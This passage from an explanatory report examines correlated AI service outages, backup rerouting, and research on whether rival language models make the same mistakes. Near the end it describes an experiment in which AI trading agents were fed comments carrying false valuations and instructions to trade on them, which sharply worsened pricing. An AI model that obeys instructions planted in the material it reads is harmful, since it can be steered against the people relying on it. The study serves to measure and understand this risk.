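Anthropic may have been one of those partners. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. If the Memphis outage caused Anthropic's problem, a business that used Claude with Grok as its backup relied on two services that partly depended on the same site. But no public statement has confirmed this link. OpenAI's explanation points to a fault of its own, so at least part of the overlap may have been a coincidence.

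Some backups would probably have worked that morning. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, found no fault listed on Google's status page for Gemini, and one user joked that Gemini was the only coding model still available. Hundreds of people reported problems with Gemini on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, a small number for such a large service. Meanwhile, the coding tool Cursor reported degraded service for its Grok models and other features, including its cloud agents.

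Outages have also become more frequent, by one measure. The network-testing company Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports that Americans made to Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It counted a day as a disruption day for a service if reports exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

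| Quarter | Disruption days across the four services |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 6 |
| October to December 2025 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 51 |

Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in early 2026, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The rise partly reflects Claude's growth. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period, so having more users by 2026 made it easier to pass ten times that median. ChatGPT had few disruption days, but they drew many more reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

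These counts cover each service separately, so they don't show how often several failed together. Some overlap would happen by chance. If Claude's 39 days and Gemini's seven fell independently within the 90-day quarter, about three of Gemini's would have coincided with Claude's. In September, all three services failed within the same hour, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

The clearest evidence of shared causes comes from cloud computing. Ookla cites an Amazon Web Services failure on 20 October 2025 and a Microsoft Azure failure nine days later, and says users of AI services noticed both. Two AI providers that rent from the same cloud company could fail together even if their models had nothing in common.

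A backup can also fail because too many businesses switch to it at once. If three providers of equal size share the market and one fails, the other two each need 50% more capacity to serve everyone. Trout and colleagues want the industry to develop shared rules for rerouting requests, so that one provider's failure doesn't overload the rest. Currently, each developer decides how to reroute requests, and many would presumably choose the same backup.

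All of this evidence concerns services that stopped or returned errors. After a bad update at one company, a business that noticed the fault could still switch to a backup provider, unless that provider lacked capacity.

### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

Even without an update, models from different companies can go wrong in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes the most direct test of this. Researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers.

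A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. For each model, the researchers estimated how much of its trading was explained by the gap between price and true value, and removed that part. They then measured how closely the two models in each of the 21 possible pairs matched in their remaining trading.

Pairs of more capable models tended to match more closely in their remaining behaviour. This held whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning ($p < 0.001$), or with ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers ($p = 0.001$). Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference ($p = 0.28$ and $0.39$).

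The researchers used a version of the variance formula to work out what this means for a group of models. The variance of one model's remaining behaviour was 0.021. Averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between them. Averaging seven independent models would have reduced it to 0.003.

The finding about companies is weak because it rests on few pairs. The seven models came from a set of eight, with two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, too few to show that sharing a company doesn't matter. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the results are less certain than they would be for independent pairs with the same p-values. Weaker models may have matched less simply because their answers were more random. The most capable model in the set was Claude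 Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since surpassed, so the trend might not continue among the strongest models of late 2026.

The remaining behaviour was not always a mistake either, since a trader can have good reasons to consider more than the gap in value. The same paper cites a 2025 study that measured mistakes directly. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

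The researchers also ran a simulated market to see when similar behaviour does harm. AI traders dealt in one asset over 100 rounds, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through, then fell to 90 at about two thirds. Each run used only one family of AI model, so none tested a mixture of models from different companies.

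When the AI traders had accurate information, their similarity was useful because adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments per round that claimed the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only AI traders was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

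This test is harsh because the false comments also included instructions, which might make a model that follows instructions well do worse. It also tests the effect of bad information, with no change to any model. An equivalent for businesses would be a new kind of forged invoice that every company's model wrongly accepted at once.

The researchers divide the similarity between agents into a part that comes from sharing a model family and a part that comes from sharing circumstances, such as reading the same news. Mixing models from different companies removes only the first part. This is somewhat reassuring about updates, because the similarity caused by a bad update to one family belongs mainly to that part.

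The manufacturer could use this when choosing a model for the second agent that approves its payments. If the first agent entered an order number as the amount after a bad update, a second agent running on another company's model would probably catch the mistake. It would be less likely to catch a well-made forged invoice, which might fool both models.
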